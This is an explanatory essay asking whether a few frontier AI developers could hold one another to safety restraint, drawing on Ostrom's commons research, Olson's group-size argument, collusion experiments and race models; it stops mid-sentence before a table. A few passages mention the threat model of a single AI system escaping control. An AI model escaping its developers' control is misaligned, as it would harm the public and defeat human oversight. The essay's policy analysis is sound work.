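# Can a Few Frontier AI Developers Govern Themselves? Ostrom's Conditions for Self-Governance Applied

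## Ostrom's account of self-governed commons and the question about AI developers

In the study of shared resources, self-governance means that users make, monitor and enforce their own rules, with or without official backing. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages, irrigation communities and fisheries that had managed this, some for centuries, and others that had tried and failed. She compared them to identify conditions that make success more likely. She won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for this work.

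Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, face a similar problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are leading examples. Any of them can exercise restraint, which means delaying, limiting or testing a more capable model for safety, at some disadvantage to itself. Much of the benefit goes to other people, and a developer that holds back alone may only lose ground to a rival. Could so few companies, and the few states behind them (chiefly the United States and China), hold one another to restraint without a central authority? Ostrom's conditions offer a way to approach that question, although she worked them out for pastures, forests, fisheries and water.

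### The overgrazed pasture and the two usual remedies

In a 1968 article in *Science*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while the damage from the extra grazing comes later and falls on everyone who uses the pasture. Each herder therefore has reason to keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

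Ostrom's *Reflections on the Commons* (1990), the opening chapter of her book, presents the argument as a game between two herders. If each grazes only half the animals the meadow can feed, each earns 10. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one keeps to the limit, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whether the other keeps to the limit (11 instead of 10) or overgrazes (zero instead of a loss of 1). So both overgraze and earn nothing, when they could have earned 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation in it is to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any.

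Scholars who accepted this picture usually recommended that the state either run the resource or divide it into private property. Hardin himself wrote of "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which sounds close to self-government, but Ostrom thought the phrase ambiguous because he relied so much on central regulators.

Ostrom objected that the model treats the rules of the game as fixed. The prisoners in the original story cannot change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail. Herders are often free to talk, agree on a limit, pay someone to enforce it and share the cost. She did not claim that they always will, or that the result always works. Herders can misjudge how much grazing the meadow can support, their monitoring can break down, and an enforcer can fail to act as promised.

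She also objected that both remedies assume a state that does its part well and at little cost. In Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, governments nationalized forests that villages had managed for themselves. Some national agencies wrote elaborate regulations but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and they paid the foresters they had so little that many took bribes. Forests that had been closed to outsiders became, in effect, open to anyone.

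### Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom based her account on the anthropologist Robert Netting's work there. Families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows privately, while the high summer pastures and the forests belong to the community. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate these common lands.

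The central rule, in regulations of 1517, limited each citizen to as many cows on the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Families grew hay for winter feed on their own plots, so the rule tied each household's use of the common land to its hay supply, which was limited and visible to neighbours. Buying land in the village gave an outsider no right to the common pasture, and the existing members decided whom to admit.

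A village official enforced the limit. He could fine anyone who exceeded it, and he kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to check. Checking took little effort because herdsmen tended all the cows together on the mountain, and the village already had to count each family's cows on arrival to determine its share of the summer's cheese. A family that hid a cow from the count would have given up the cheese for it. Owners maintained the paths, roads and corrals through work or fees, usually in proportion to the cattle they sent. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials.

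The land has kept its productivity for centuries, and Netting credited tight controls with preventing overgrazing. Late marriage, widely spaced births and emigration also helped by limiting the number of people living off the land until the population grew in the nineteenth century. Netting warned against treating Törbel as the model for every alpine village. Still, some form of common ownership covers about four-fifths of Switzerland's alpine territory, and the literature that Ostrom drew on rarely reports overuse. More recent historical work by Haller et al. describes Swiss corporations of citizens that have managed pastures and forests in common for several centuries.

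The rule, the count and the fine made an extra cow worth less to its owner and gave each family in Törbel reason to believe the others were keeping to the limit. The system could therefore work without anyone being unusually selfless.

### The eight design principles

The particular rules in Ostrom's long-lasting cases differed widely. Irrigators near Valencia took water in turn, for as long as their crops needed it; those in nearby Murcia each had a fixed time slot. She therefore looked for features at a more general level and found eight, which she called design principles. In plain words:

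1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. The rules on taking suit local conditions, and they match the work, materials or money that users must put in.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the state of the resource and the conduct of the users, and these monitors either are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence (graduated sanctions).
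6. Users and their officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organizations sit inside larger ones, and each layer handles its own share of the work.

The fourth and fifth principles, monitoring and graduated sanctions, surprised Ostrom most. Watching a neighbour takes time and loses the watcher goodwill, while the whole group benefits, so theorists predicted that nobody would do it. In the long-lasting cases, users did monitor each other, and their first penalties were very light. In the fifteenth-century irrigation system of Castellón, on the Spanish coast, guards recorded more than one fine a day, but the fines were a few pennies at most, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once.

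To explain this, Ostrom borrowed an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who studied why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them, but only while they believe that others are paying too. On this account, monitoring deters cheats and also reassures everyone else that others are complying, and a small fine is often enough to remind an otherwise cooperative person that the rule still applies.

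Ostrom called the list speculative and was not yet willing to say that any of its eight principles was necessary for success.

### How well the principles have held up

Twenty years later Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies relevant to the principles. From the more detailed ones they drew 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation water. For each case they recorded whether long-term management had succeeded or clearly failed, and which principles the community's arrangements satisfied. They split three of the principles in two because each contained two separate conditions.

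| Condition | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
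| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap, local dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts the right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers of organization | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common among the successes. The gap is widest for monitors who answer to the users, which nearly all the successes had and only one failure did. It is smaller for having monitors at all, since about a third of the failures had them too. The gap is smallest for the last two conditions in the table, official acceptance and nested organization. Most of the failed communities also had these, so neither seems to help a group much by itself.

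These are correlations, and some rest on few cases (only nine failures had usable information on whom the monitors answered to). The reviewers generally accepted the original researchers' judgement of what had succeeded. Causation can also run in the other direction. One study in the review, of 95 community forests in India, found that villages with guards had worse forests, and concluded that villagers tend to hire guards once a forest is already in poor condition. Many of the 77 cases also lacked information on several of the principles. Cox and colleagues therefore tested each principle separately, so their results don't show which combinations lead to success.

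The critics they reviewed mostly argued from theory. The most common complaint was that sharp boundaries do not suit every group. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Other critics held that people bound together by family, church and shared labour hardly need penalties, and pointed to villages in western Zimbabwe that preferred to spend their time reaching consensus. Both objections concern people with dense social ties, so they apply less to commercial rivals, who have fewer such ties to substitute for formal rules.

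### Which groups adopt rules in the first place

The eight principles describe groups that already govern themselves. In the last chapter of her book, Ostrom offered a second list to explain why some groups start governing themselves and others never do. This list matters at least as much for AI developers, who would have to build most of their institutions from nothing.

Ostrom imagined users in a remote place under a government indifferent to what they do. She identified six traits that make such users more likely to adopt better rules. First, most of them agree that they will be harmed unless the rules change. Second, the proposed rules would affect most of them in similar ways. Third, they care about the resource's future (in economists' terms, they have a low discount rate). Fourth, gathering information, changing the rules and enforcing them all take little money or effort. Fifth, they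 already trust one another to return favours. Sixth, their group is relatively small and stable.

Ostrom deliberately listed the traits she thought most important first, though she called the ordering weak. She noted that scholars had paid considerable attention to group size, but she considered each of the other five traits more important. She also used "small" in a relative sense, since the resources she studied each supported between 50 and 15,000 people. A handful of frontier developers is tiny by comparison, and a separate experimental literature examines how small numbers affect cooperation. But being few is only half of the last item on the list, and it does not make the developers agree about the danger, trust one another, or value the distant future over next year's revenue.

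A group also does not need every trait if a government helps. Groundwater users in mid-twentieth-century southern California were numerous and had conflicting interests. They knew little about their basins, discounted the future fairly heavily and would not rely on voluntary reciprocity. They still negotiated limits on pumping in three basins and kept to them. Public agencies supplied much of the geological information, a court gave their settlement legal force, and state law let them set up special districts. Ostrom doubted that they could have succeeded under an indifferent government. But such support does not guarantee success, since water users in the Mojave Desert had the same courts and agencies and failed.

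### What AI developers might hold in common

Applying Ostrom's account to AI first requires identifying the shared resource. Ostrom defined a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people from using and that each user's take reduces for the others, as when one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for other boats. A public good is equally hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others, as with a weather forecast. Ostrom also distinguished the resource, such as a fishing ground, from what people take out of it, such as tons of fish. A renewable resource lasts as long as users on average take no more than it replaces.

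In one of her notes, Ostrom gives a practical test for telling a pure public good from a common-pool resource. People who help pay for a pure public good have no reason to mind who else uses it, as long as enough others share the cost, but people who help maintain a common-pool resource care a lot about how many others use it, and when and where, even if all of them contribute too.

Some of what goes into AI is easy to classify. Computing hardware is a private good, because its owner can keep others from using it. Published safety research is a public good, because any number of companies can read the same paper. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that shared data, models and knowledge can still form a commons. Copying a dataset takes nothing away from it, but hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence use labour and capacity that can run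 short. This argument suits arrangements such as data cooperatives and openly licensed models, where people deliberately pool something. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles to the internal rules of firms that deploy AI agents. A pact of restraint among rival developers differs from both cases. At least three things might count as its shared resource, and the assessments below apply Ostrom's definition to matters she never discussed.

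Suppose the world has a limited margin of safety and can absorb only so much hasty AI development before something goes badly wrong. It is hard to stop a company with enough hardware from using some of that margin, and each reckless release leaves less for the others. The margin would then be a common-pool resource, closely resembling one of Ostrom's own examples, the amount of waste a stream can absorb in a year. Better safety research would enlarge the margin.

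The comparison holds only if risks accumulate across developers. If the main danger is a single system that escapes control, ten careful developers and one careless one may be hardly safer than eleven careless ones, and there is no gradually depleting resource to ration. Safety then looks like a public good that any one member can ruin for everyone, including billions of people who would benefit from it but don't belong to the group. Ostrom deliberately left such situations out of her study, choosing cases in which users could hurt one another but could not do major harm to outsiders.

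Public trust in AI developers is partly a public good and partly each company's private asset. A serious accident at one company could bring suspicion and strict regulation on all of them, and no developer can reserve the industry's reputation for its own use. Trust can recover with time, as a fish stock can, but ordinary use does not deplete it. A company that sells a reliable product to trusting customers leaves trust as high as before, and perhaps higher. Only misconduct and accidents reduce it. Developers can also build reputations of their own, and a company that gains customers whenever a rival is disgraced has a weaker motive to protect trust in the industry as a whole.

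**Time for safety research.** Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. If the leading developers all waited six months, every safety team in the world would gain six months, and one team's use of them would take nothing from another's. In that respect time is a public good, and each developer contributes to it by holding back. By the practical test, however, time looks less like a public good, because a developer that is holding back cares a lot about how many rivals are still racing. One company that pushes ahead shortens the time left for everybody. Developers would therefore be sharing a public good that any one of them can destroy by going faster.

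None of the three is a natural resource like the pastures Ostrom studied, but how much that matters depends on which part of her account is used. She held that whatever follows from the difficulty of keeping people out, including free-riding, applies to both public goods and common-pool resources. She also regarded making and enforcing rules as supplying a local collective good. Her findings on monitoring and penalties are therefore plausibly relevant even if safety or time is strictly a public good. She expected them to apply to collective goods, at least on a small scale.

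Her findings on rationing transfer less well to AI developers. Törbel could divide its pasture by counting cows, a unit everyone accepted. Developers could count the computing power used to train a model, but the same amount can produce a harmless system or a dangerous one, depending on what the developer does with it. Without an agreed unit, developers can dispute whether anyone has taken too much.

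AI developers would also have trouble seeing the damage. Ostrom noted that herders who milk their animals find out within a day when the grazing is poor, while those who raise animals for meat find out late or never. Groundwater users have a harder time still because their resource is out of sight. A shrinking margin of safety would be similarly hard to see, so developers would be less likely to share a judgement that harm is coming, which is the first and most important trait on Ostrom's second list.

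The people in Ostrom's successful cases also had time to make mistakes and correct them. The fishers of Alanya, Turkey, spent more than a decade on trial and error before settling on a fair way to share fishing spots, and irrigators elsewhere rebuilt dams that the first heavy rain had destroyed. Ostrom thought such errors, perhaps even disasters, were part of how users learn what their resource can sustain. A fishery can recover from a bad season if enough fish survive, but if the worst fears about advanced AI are right, its developers may have no chance to correct a rule that fails.

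## What a small number of members does for cooperation

There are few frontier developers, and a few companies seem likely to reach and keep an agreement more easily than a thousand would. The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known case for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Later research in villages and laboratories supports parts of his case and contradicts others.

### Olson's argument

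Olson asked when a self-interested member of a group would pay for a collective good, which benefits every member, including those who pay nothing. If the good is worth V to the whole group and one member receives a fraction F of that value, that member gains by paying the entire cost C whenever F × V is greater than C.

Suppose a flood wall costs 10 and saves the landowners behind it 60 in all. Three equal landowners would each save 20, so any one of them would gain by building the wall alone. Ten equal landowners would each save 6, so none would build it alone. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, as in the group of three. Even a privileged group tends to provide too little of the good. A landowner who builds alone pays for every extra foot of height but receives only a third of the extra protection, so he builds the wall too low.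 If the holdings are unequal, the smaller owners can leave the job to the largest.

Olson also thought that members of a small group notice one another's conduct. In what he called an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the collective good alone, but if one stops contributing, the others feel the loss and may stop too. Fear of this can keep everyone contributing. Olson considered the outcome uncertain and thought such a group would need some coordination to get the good at all. In a very large group, nobody notices one missing contribution, so he expected members to contribute only under compulsion or for a private reward.

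Applied to AI, Olson's categories lead to different conclusions for different kinds of restraint. A company whose product might injure its own customers has reason to test it whatever its rivals do. Pacing is different, because a developer that delays alone puts itself at a disadvantage but gains the world little time if its rivals press on. For pacing, the developers are at best an intermediate group, and their restraint depends heavily on whether they would notice if one of them stopped cooperating. With few developers, there are few companies to watch, but a secret training run could still go unnoticed.

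Olson treated firms in a market as a separate case. When firms agree to hold back output to raise the price, a firm that stays out can expand and take much of the gain, so the rest need almost everyone to join. Any firm whose consent they need can then hold out for better terms. A pact among three AI developers would face the same difficulty. Each developer would have only two others to persuade, but either one could block the pact by refusing to join.

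*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, by the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, disputes Olson's general rule that small groups are more effective. It models groups that lobby against each other for a prize. If the cost of lobbying rises at least as fast as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective, even when members must divide the prize. A large group can spread the work so thinly that each member has little to do. Developers who must each hold back their own most capable model can't spread the burden that way, so the objection weakens the general rule more than it weakens Olson's case for small numbers here.

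### Group sizes in the field

Olson's privileged groups have a handful of members, far fewer than the 50 to 15,000 people in each of Ostrom's cases. The 84 irrigators from two canals near Valencia who approved rules for sharing water in 1435 were near the bottom of her range. None of her successful groups had as few as eight members, so their success cannot be attributed to having so few.

Ostrom also chose small-scale resources partly because self-organization is easy to observe there. She compared this to a biologist studying a process in the simplest organism that shows it clearly. The people she studied drew much of their income from the resource, which gave them strong motives to protect it. She acknowledged that their efforts to organize may be somewhat exaggerated as a result. A frontier developer, by contrast, earns its income from the models it sells and can prosper, at least in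 the short run, while the margin of safety shrinks.

Some much larger groups have also managed shared resources well. *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes the Kuna Indians of Panama, who administer their natural resources on a large scale and in the early 1980s set up a park and botanical sanctuary covering 600 square kilometres. FAO attributes much of this success to a strong authority structure and norms that all the Kuna share. Competing AI companies have no such common authority, so they have a greater need for any advantage that comes from being few.

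Poteete and Ostrom (2004), in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, drew on research on forest users by an international network of field teams and concluded that the relationship between group size and at least some forms of collective action is not linear. For example, Agrawal and Goyal (2001) found that, in villages in the Indian Himalaya, middle-sized groups were better at providing forest guards than small or large ones. A small village may watch its members easily but struggle to raise a guard's pay. Poteete and Ostrom added that size can be a result of good institutions as well as a cause, since a community's own rules help to decide who belongs. This last point hardly applies to frontier developers, because their number depends mostly on the cost of computing hardware and the scarcity of skilled staff.

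The most careful field measurement of how group size affects cooperation comes from the Wolong Nature Reserve in Sichuan, China. Starting in 2001, the reserve's administration paid about 1,100 rural households to guard forest against illegal logging. It assigned each parcel to a group of one to 16 households, and households could not choose their parcel or partners. If inspectors found illegal logging on a parcel, every household in the group lost some of its payment unless the group had reported the culprit.

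Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, compared these groups while controlling for other differences, such as distance from the road. Households in groups of eight or nine put in the most work, about nine days a year each. Forest cover grew most under groups of nine, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007. Larger and smaller groups did worse.

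Yang and colleagues traced the curve to two opposing effects. Each additional household made a given household 15% more likely to free-ride, as Olson would have predicted, but also strengthened enforcement inside the group by 10%. Groups with strong enforcement had 52% less free-riding than groups with weak enforcement. Larger groups had more labour to call on, and their members put more social pressure on one another.

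The administration formed the groups, so the result is less likely to reflect successful groups attracting more members. But the figure of nine does not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues expected the best size to vary with circumstances, and Wolong had a well-funded authority that paid the groups and inspected their parcels twice a year. The reason the smallest groups fell short may also apply to AI developers. If one of three developers breaks an agreement, only two remain to put pressure on it, and each may prefer to leave that to the other.

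### Laboratory groups that share a public good

Olson's landowners stop building the wall when their number rises from three to ten because each one's share of the benefit shrinks. With a pure public good, such as a weather forecast, each person's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows. To test whether group size itself affects cooperation, an experimenter has to add members while holding constant what each receives from a contribution.

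*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports an experiment with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 students. In each of ten rounds, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. The private account paid the student one cent per token. The group account paid every member of the group 0.30 cents in some groups, and 0.75 cents in others, for each token anyone contributed. A student always earned more by keeping a token than by contributing it, but the group as a whole earned most if everyone contributed everything.

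At the lower return, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10. At the higher return, group size made no discernible difference. Most of the students played over several weeks for extra course credit, which might have made them careless. So Isaac and colleagues repeated the game with groups of 40 in a single sitting for cash, and contributions were even higher.

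The most likely reason is that large groups had more to gain. At the lower return, full cooperation raised each member's earnings by 10 cents a round in a group of four, and by $14.50 in a group of 100. Even so, by the last round nearly 40% of the students in the groups of 100 contributed nothing. An earlier experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups free-rode more when adding members reduced each member's return. Olson's arithmetic therefore seems to hold only where members divide the benefit.

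Developers don't have to divide the benefit of avoiding an AI catastrophe, so survival would be worth as much to each developer's executives with twenty developers as with three. If small numbers help developers cooperate, there must be another reason, and their rivalry is the obvious place to look. Students who free-rode in these experiments deprived the others only of the contribution they withheld, but a developer that breaks a pact may also take its rivals' customers.

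### Rival sellers

Experiments on markets include that rivalry. Sellers who all keep prices high earn more than sellers who compete, but a seller who undercuts the rest earns even more for a while. Economists call this joint restraint collusion, and the law usually forbids it because buyers pay higher prices. Collusion closely resembles mutual restraint among AI developers as a problem of cooperation. Ostrom's study does not cover it, because she excluded any group that could form a cartel large enough to move the market price.

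Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, set up markets of two, three, four and five sellers. Each seller chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The same sellers met in every round and could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding output down. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash quantity, at which no seller can earn more by changing its own output alone. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some produced so much that they made almost no profit.

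Larger groups may not learn restraint even with more time. Other experimenters had found that sellers who began by competing fiercely slowly came to collude over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated that test and got the same result with two sellers, but with four, no market became permanently collusive and average output stayed above the Nash quantity throughout. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several later experiments that also found more collusion in smaller markets. One of them tested both students and business managers, and the difference between two sellers and three was not statistically significant among the managers.

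None of these sellers could talk to each other, whereas AI developers can, subject to antitrust law. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) measured how talking affects collusion. Their markets had two, four, six or eight sellers, each a student choosing a price from 0 to 100. Sellers had no production costs. The seller with the lowest price supplied all 300 units that buyers wanted, and sellers who tied split the sales. In the main experiment, the students first played 29 rounds in silence. For the next 24 rounds, they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting each price, but their promises were not binding.

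| Number of sellers | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

When sellers did not talk, only pairs kept prices well above zero. Talking raised the price in all 24 markets, most in those with four sellers, where it added 75 points. Pairs gained less because their prices were already fairly high without it.

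The larger groups were unstable even when sellers could talk. An agreement in which everyone charged 100 lasted an average of 16 rounds among four sellers, but about four rounds among six or eight. Once the lowest price had fallen below 99, markets with two sellers returned to 100 in the next round 19% of the time, compared with 1% for markets with eight. In markets with six or eight sellers, nearly a fifth of the rounds with talk ended at a price of 0 or 1.

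Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order in six markets of four sellers, letting them talk first. The price averaged 89 while the sellers could talk and 67 afterwards, though it drifted down over time once talk ended. In markets where four sellers had never talked, the average was only 6. It seems that sellers who had agreed on a price could keep to it for some time without renewing the agreement.

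The number of frontier developers falls within the range of group sizes in these experiments. At the end of 2026, three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) had the strongest public models. Including Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers would bring the count to around eight. If AI developers behave like the sellers in Huck, Normann and Oechssler's markets, three is already too many for restraint without communication. With communication, three would fall between the two group sizes that did best. Eight would be at the upper end of the range, where agreements were short-lived and sellers hardly ever repaired them.

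Those comparisons probably make cooperation among the developers look easier than it is. The students saw every rival's price at the end of each round, so no one could cheat unnoticed. All the sellers were identical, and one bad round did no lasting damage. Above all, the sellers who cooperated kept the whole benefit, whereas much of the benefit of a safer AI model goes to people outside the company that delayed its release.

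The advantage of small numbers is less clear in real cartels than in laboratory markets. A survey by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), which Fonseca and Normann discuss, found no simple relationship between an industry's concentration and the likelihood of collusion. One difficulty is that researchers can study only cartels that formed and got caught. Two firms that already keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk a secret meeting, so the smallest groups may be missing from the records because they cooperate so easily. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a later experiment with two, four and six sellers, in which pairs again colluded without talking more easily than larger groups did.

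### A model of pledges among AI researchers

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) applied the question of group size to AI in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, which models when researchers would follow the many voluntary, unenforced codes of AI ethics. The model sorts 100 researchers at random into groups of equal size, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with the same endowment and either gives up a fraction c of it to follow the code or ignores the code. If too few members of a group follow the code, then with probability r everyone in that group loses a fraction m of the endowment.

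Within any one group, members who ignore the code always do better than those who follow it, because all members share the same outcome but only those who comply take the loss from complying. Following the code can still give a higher payoff on average, since one researcher's choice may decide whether the group reaches its threshold. Take a group of two that needs one member to comply, and suppose that each starts with a payoff of 1.0, which complying lowers by 0.1 and failure lowers by 0.5 on average. If the other member ignores the code, a researcher gets 0.9 by complying and 0.5 by ignoring it. If the other member complies, the researcher gets 0.9 by complying and 1.0 by ignoring the code. In a very large group, one person's choice almost never decides the outcome, so ignoring the code gives the higher payoff.

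Researchers in the model compare themselves with randomly chosen others and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so compliance spreads when compliers earn more on average across the whole population. LaCroix and Mohseni showed that smaller groups, a lighter burden of compliance and a higher expected loss from failure (r multiplied by m) all favour compliance. A lower threshold generally does too. Only the product of r and m matters, so an unlikely disaster can have the same effect as a smaller but likelier loss. Researchers respond to the loss they perceive, so underrating a real danger weakens their incentive to comply.

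LaCroix and Mohseni concluded from this that codes should target small, independent groups, ask for little at first and leave participation voluntary. They offered these conclusions as tentative hypotheses to combine with other evidence. Even when following the code required little, the simulated population could spend most of its time with nearly everyone ignoring it.

The result supports a pact among frontier developers less than it may appear to. LaCroix and Mohseni assumed that anyone who promises to comply does so, and they left out punishment and reward. Their small groups are part of a large population, where one laboratory can copy another's success and a group that fails harms only itself. The frontier developers are a single group with no similar groups to copy, and one company's failure could harm all the others. If a single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, every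 developer has to comply, which is the highest possible threshold. Researchers in the model rarely reached or kept to a high one.

### Disagreement over whether the number of developers matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to develop powerful AI in which extra teams can make a disaster more likely. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all leaders of OpenAI, proposed that the leading projects might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capabilities. They did not base their proposal on the number of projects, but such an agreement is easier to imagine among a few projects than among hundreds. They also wanted a new international organization to back the agreement, which fits the evidence from the seller experiments that unenforced promises can fail even in small groups.

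Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that having only a few leading developers offers much protection. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so. He reasoned that weaker and weaker groups would gain this capability because computing hardware is widespread and better methods keep spreading. If all the strongest developers held back together, he wrote, they would only delay this outcome unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. The experiments on sellers cannot settle this dispute because the experimenters fixed the number of sellers at the start and allowed no one else to enter.

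## Repeated dealings when one developer might win outright

A family in Törbel that hid a cow one summer would still be grazing beside the same neighbours the next. When dealings continue for years, each member has something to lose by cheating, so members can sustain an agreement that nobody would keep if they dealt only once. A race to build the most capable AI might lack this protection. If one developer could get so far ahead that it no longer needed its rivals' cooperation, the threat of losing that cooperation would not restrain it.

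In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, described AI safety as a collective action problem. It is much like the two herders' problem, except that developers rush instead of overgrazing. The three researchers analysed a single encounter between two companies.

Askell and colleagues identified five things that make taking care more attractive to a company: more trust that the other company will do the same, a larger gain when both take care, a smaller loss from taking care while the other rushes, a smaller gain from rushing while the other takes care, and a larger loss when both rush. Trust alone is not enough in a dilemma like the herders', where a herder gained more by overgrazing even if the other was sure to keep to the limit, so the payoffs have to change too. Askell and colleagues noted that repetition can change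 them, because the threat of later retaliation makes cheating now less valuable.

### How quickly the others must notice

Suppose each developer earns c in every period in which all of them hold back. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement, or defects, earns a larger amount, d, in each period until the others find out, which takes L periods (the detection lag). The others then abandon restraint for good, a response game theorists call a grim trigger, and everyone earns p, which is less than c. The discount factor, δ, measures how patient the developers are. At δ = 0.9, a dollar one period away is worth 90 cents today.

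Holding back for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Defecting brings d for L periods and p in every period after that, which adds up to [(1 − δ^L)d + δ^L p]/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as defection if

c ≥ (1 − δ^L)d + δ^L p,

which rearranges to

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The numerator is a defector's extra gain in each period before the others find out, and the denominator is the drop in its earnings when they do. A longer lag before discovery makes the left-hand side smaller, so restraint holds only up to some maximum lag.

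Suppose n developers share a prize worth 1 in each period. While all hold back, each gets 1/n. A defector takes the whole prize until the others notice, and after that nobody gets anything. With c = 1/n, d = 1 and p = 0, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. At δ = 0.9, two developers can tolerate a lag of at most six periods, because 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53 meets the required 0.5 and 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48 does not.

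Future earnings also count for less if the contest might end. If there is a 10% chance in each period that it stops for good and nobody earns anything afterwards, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| Developers | δ^L must be at least | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 | Longest lag at δ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 periods | 1 period |
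| 5 | 0.80 | 2 periods | 1 period |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period | none |

Having few developers helps because a defector in a small group gives up a larger share of the prize. With ten developers and a contest that might end, even discovering a defection after one period is too late to deter it.

Cooperation would be harder to sustain if developers knew which period would be the last than if they were uncertain. Nobody can retaliate after the final period, so every developer would defect in it. Since they would all defect then anyway, the threat of defecting in the final period could not deter anyone from defecting in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so developers would defect from the start.

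Restraint can last when this condition is met, but it is not guaranteed. A developer that expects its rivals to race gains nothing by holding back alone, so mutual racing also sustains itself. In the market experiments, the groups of four sellers that did not communicate never colluded, even over repeated rounds.

The longest tolerable lag also depends heavily on what follows a collapse. If two developers could still earn a quarter of the prize each, the lag would fall from six periods to three. If the race were so dangerous that each expected to lose the equivalent of the whole prize every period (p = −1), the lag would rise to 13.

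The most doubtful assumption is that a defector loses its advantage once it is discovered. A developer might use the hidden periods to build a lead that its rivals cannot close, and keep earning more than its original share after they find out. If its own p is as high as c, the right-hand side of the condition reaches 1 and no lag is short enough to satisfy it. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could set off a permanent race even if nobody had cheated.

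### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once, the opposite extreme from endless repetition. It assumes that the first team to build a powerful AI takes the prize. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

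A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. In equilibrium, all teams choose the same safety s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams reduce safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose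 by making its own AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues then let teams know more. At μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

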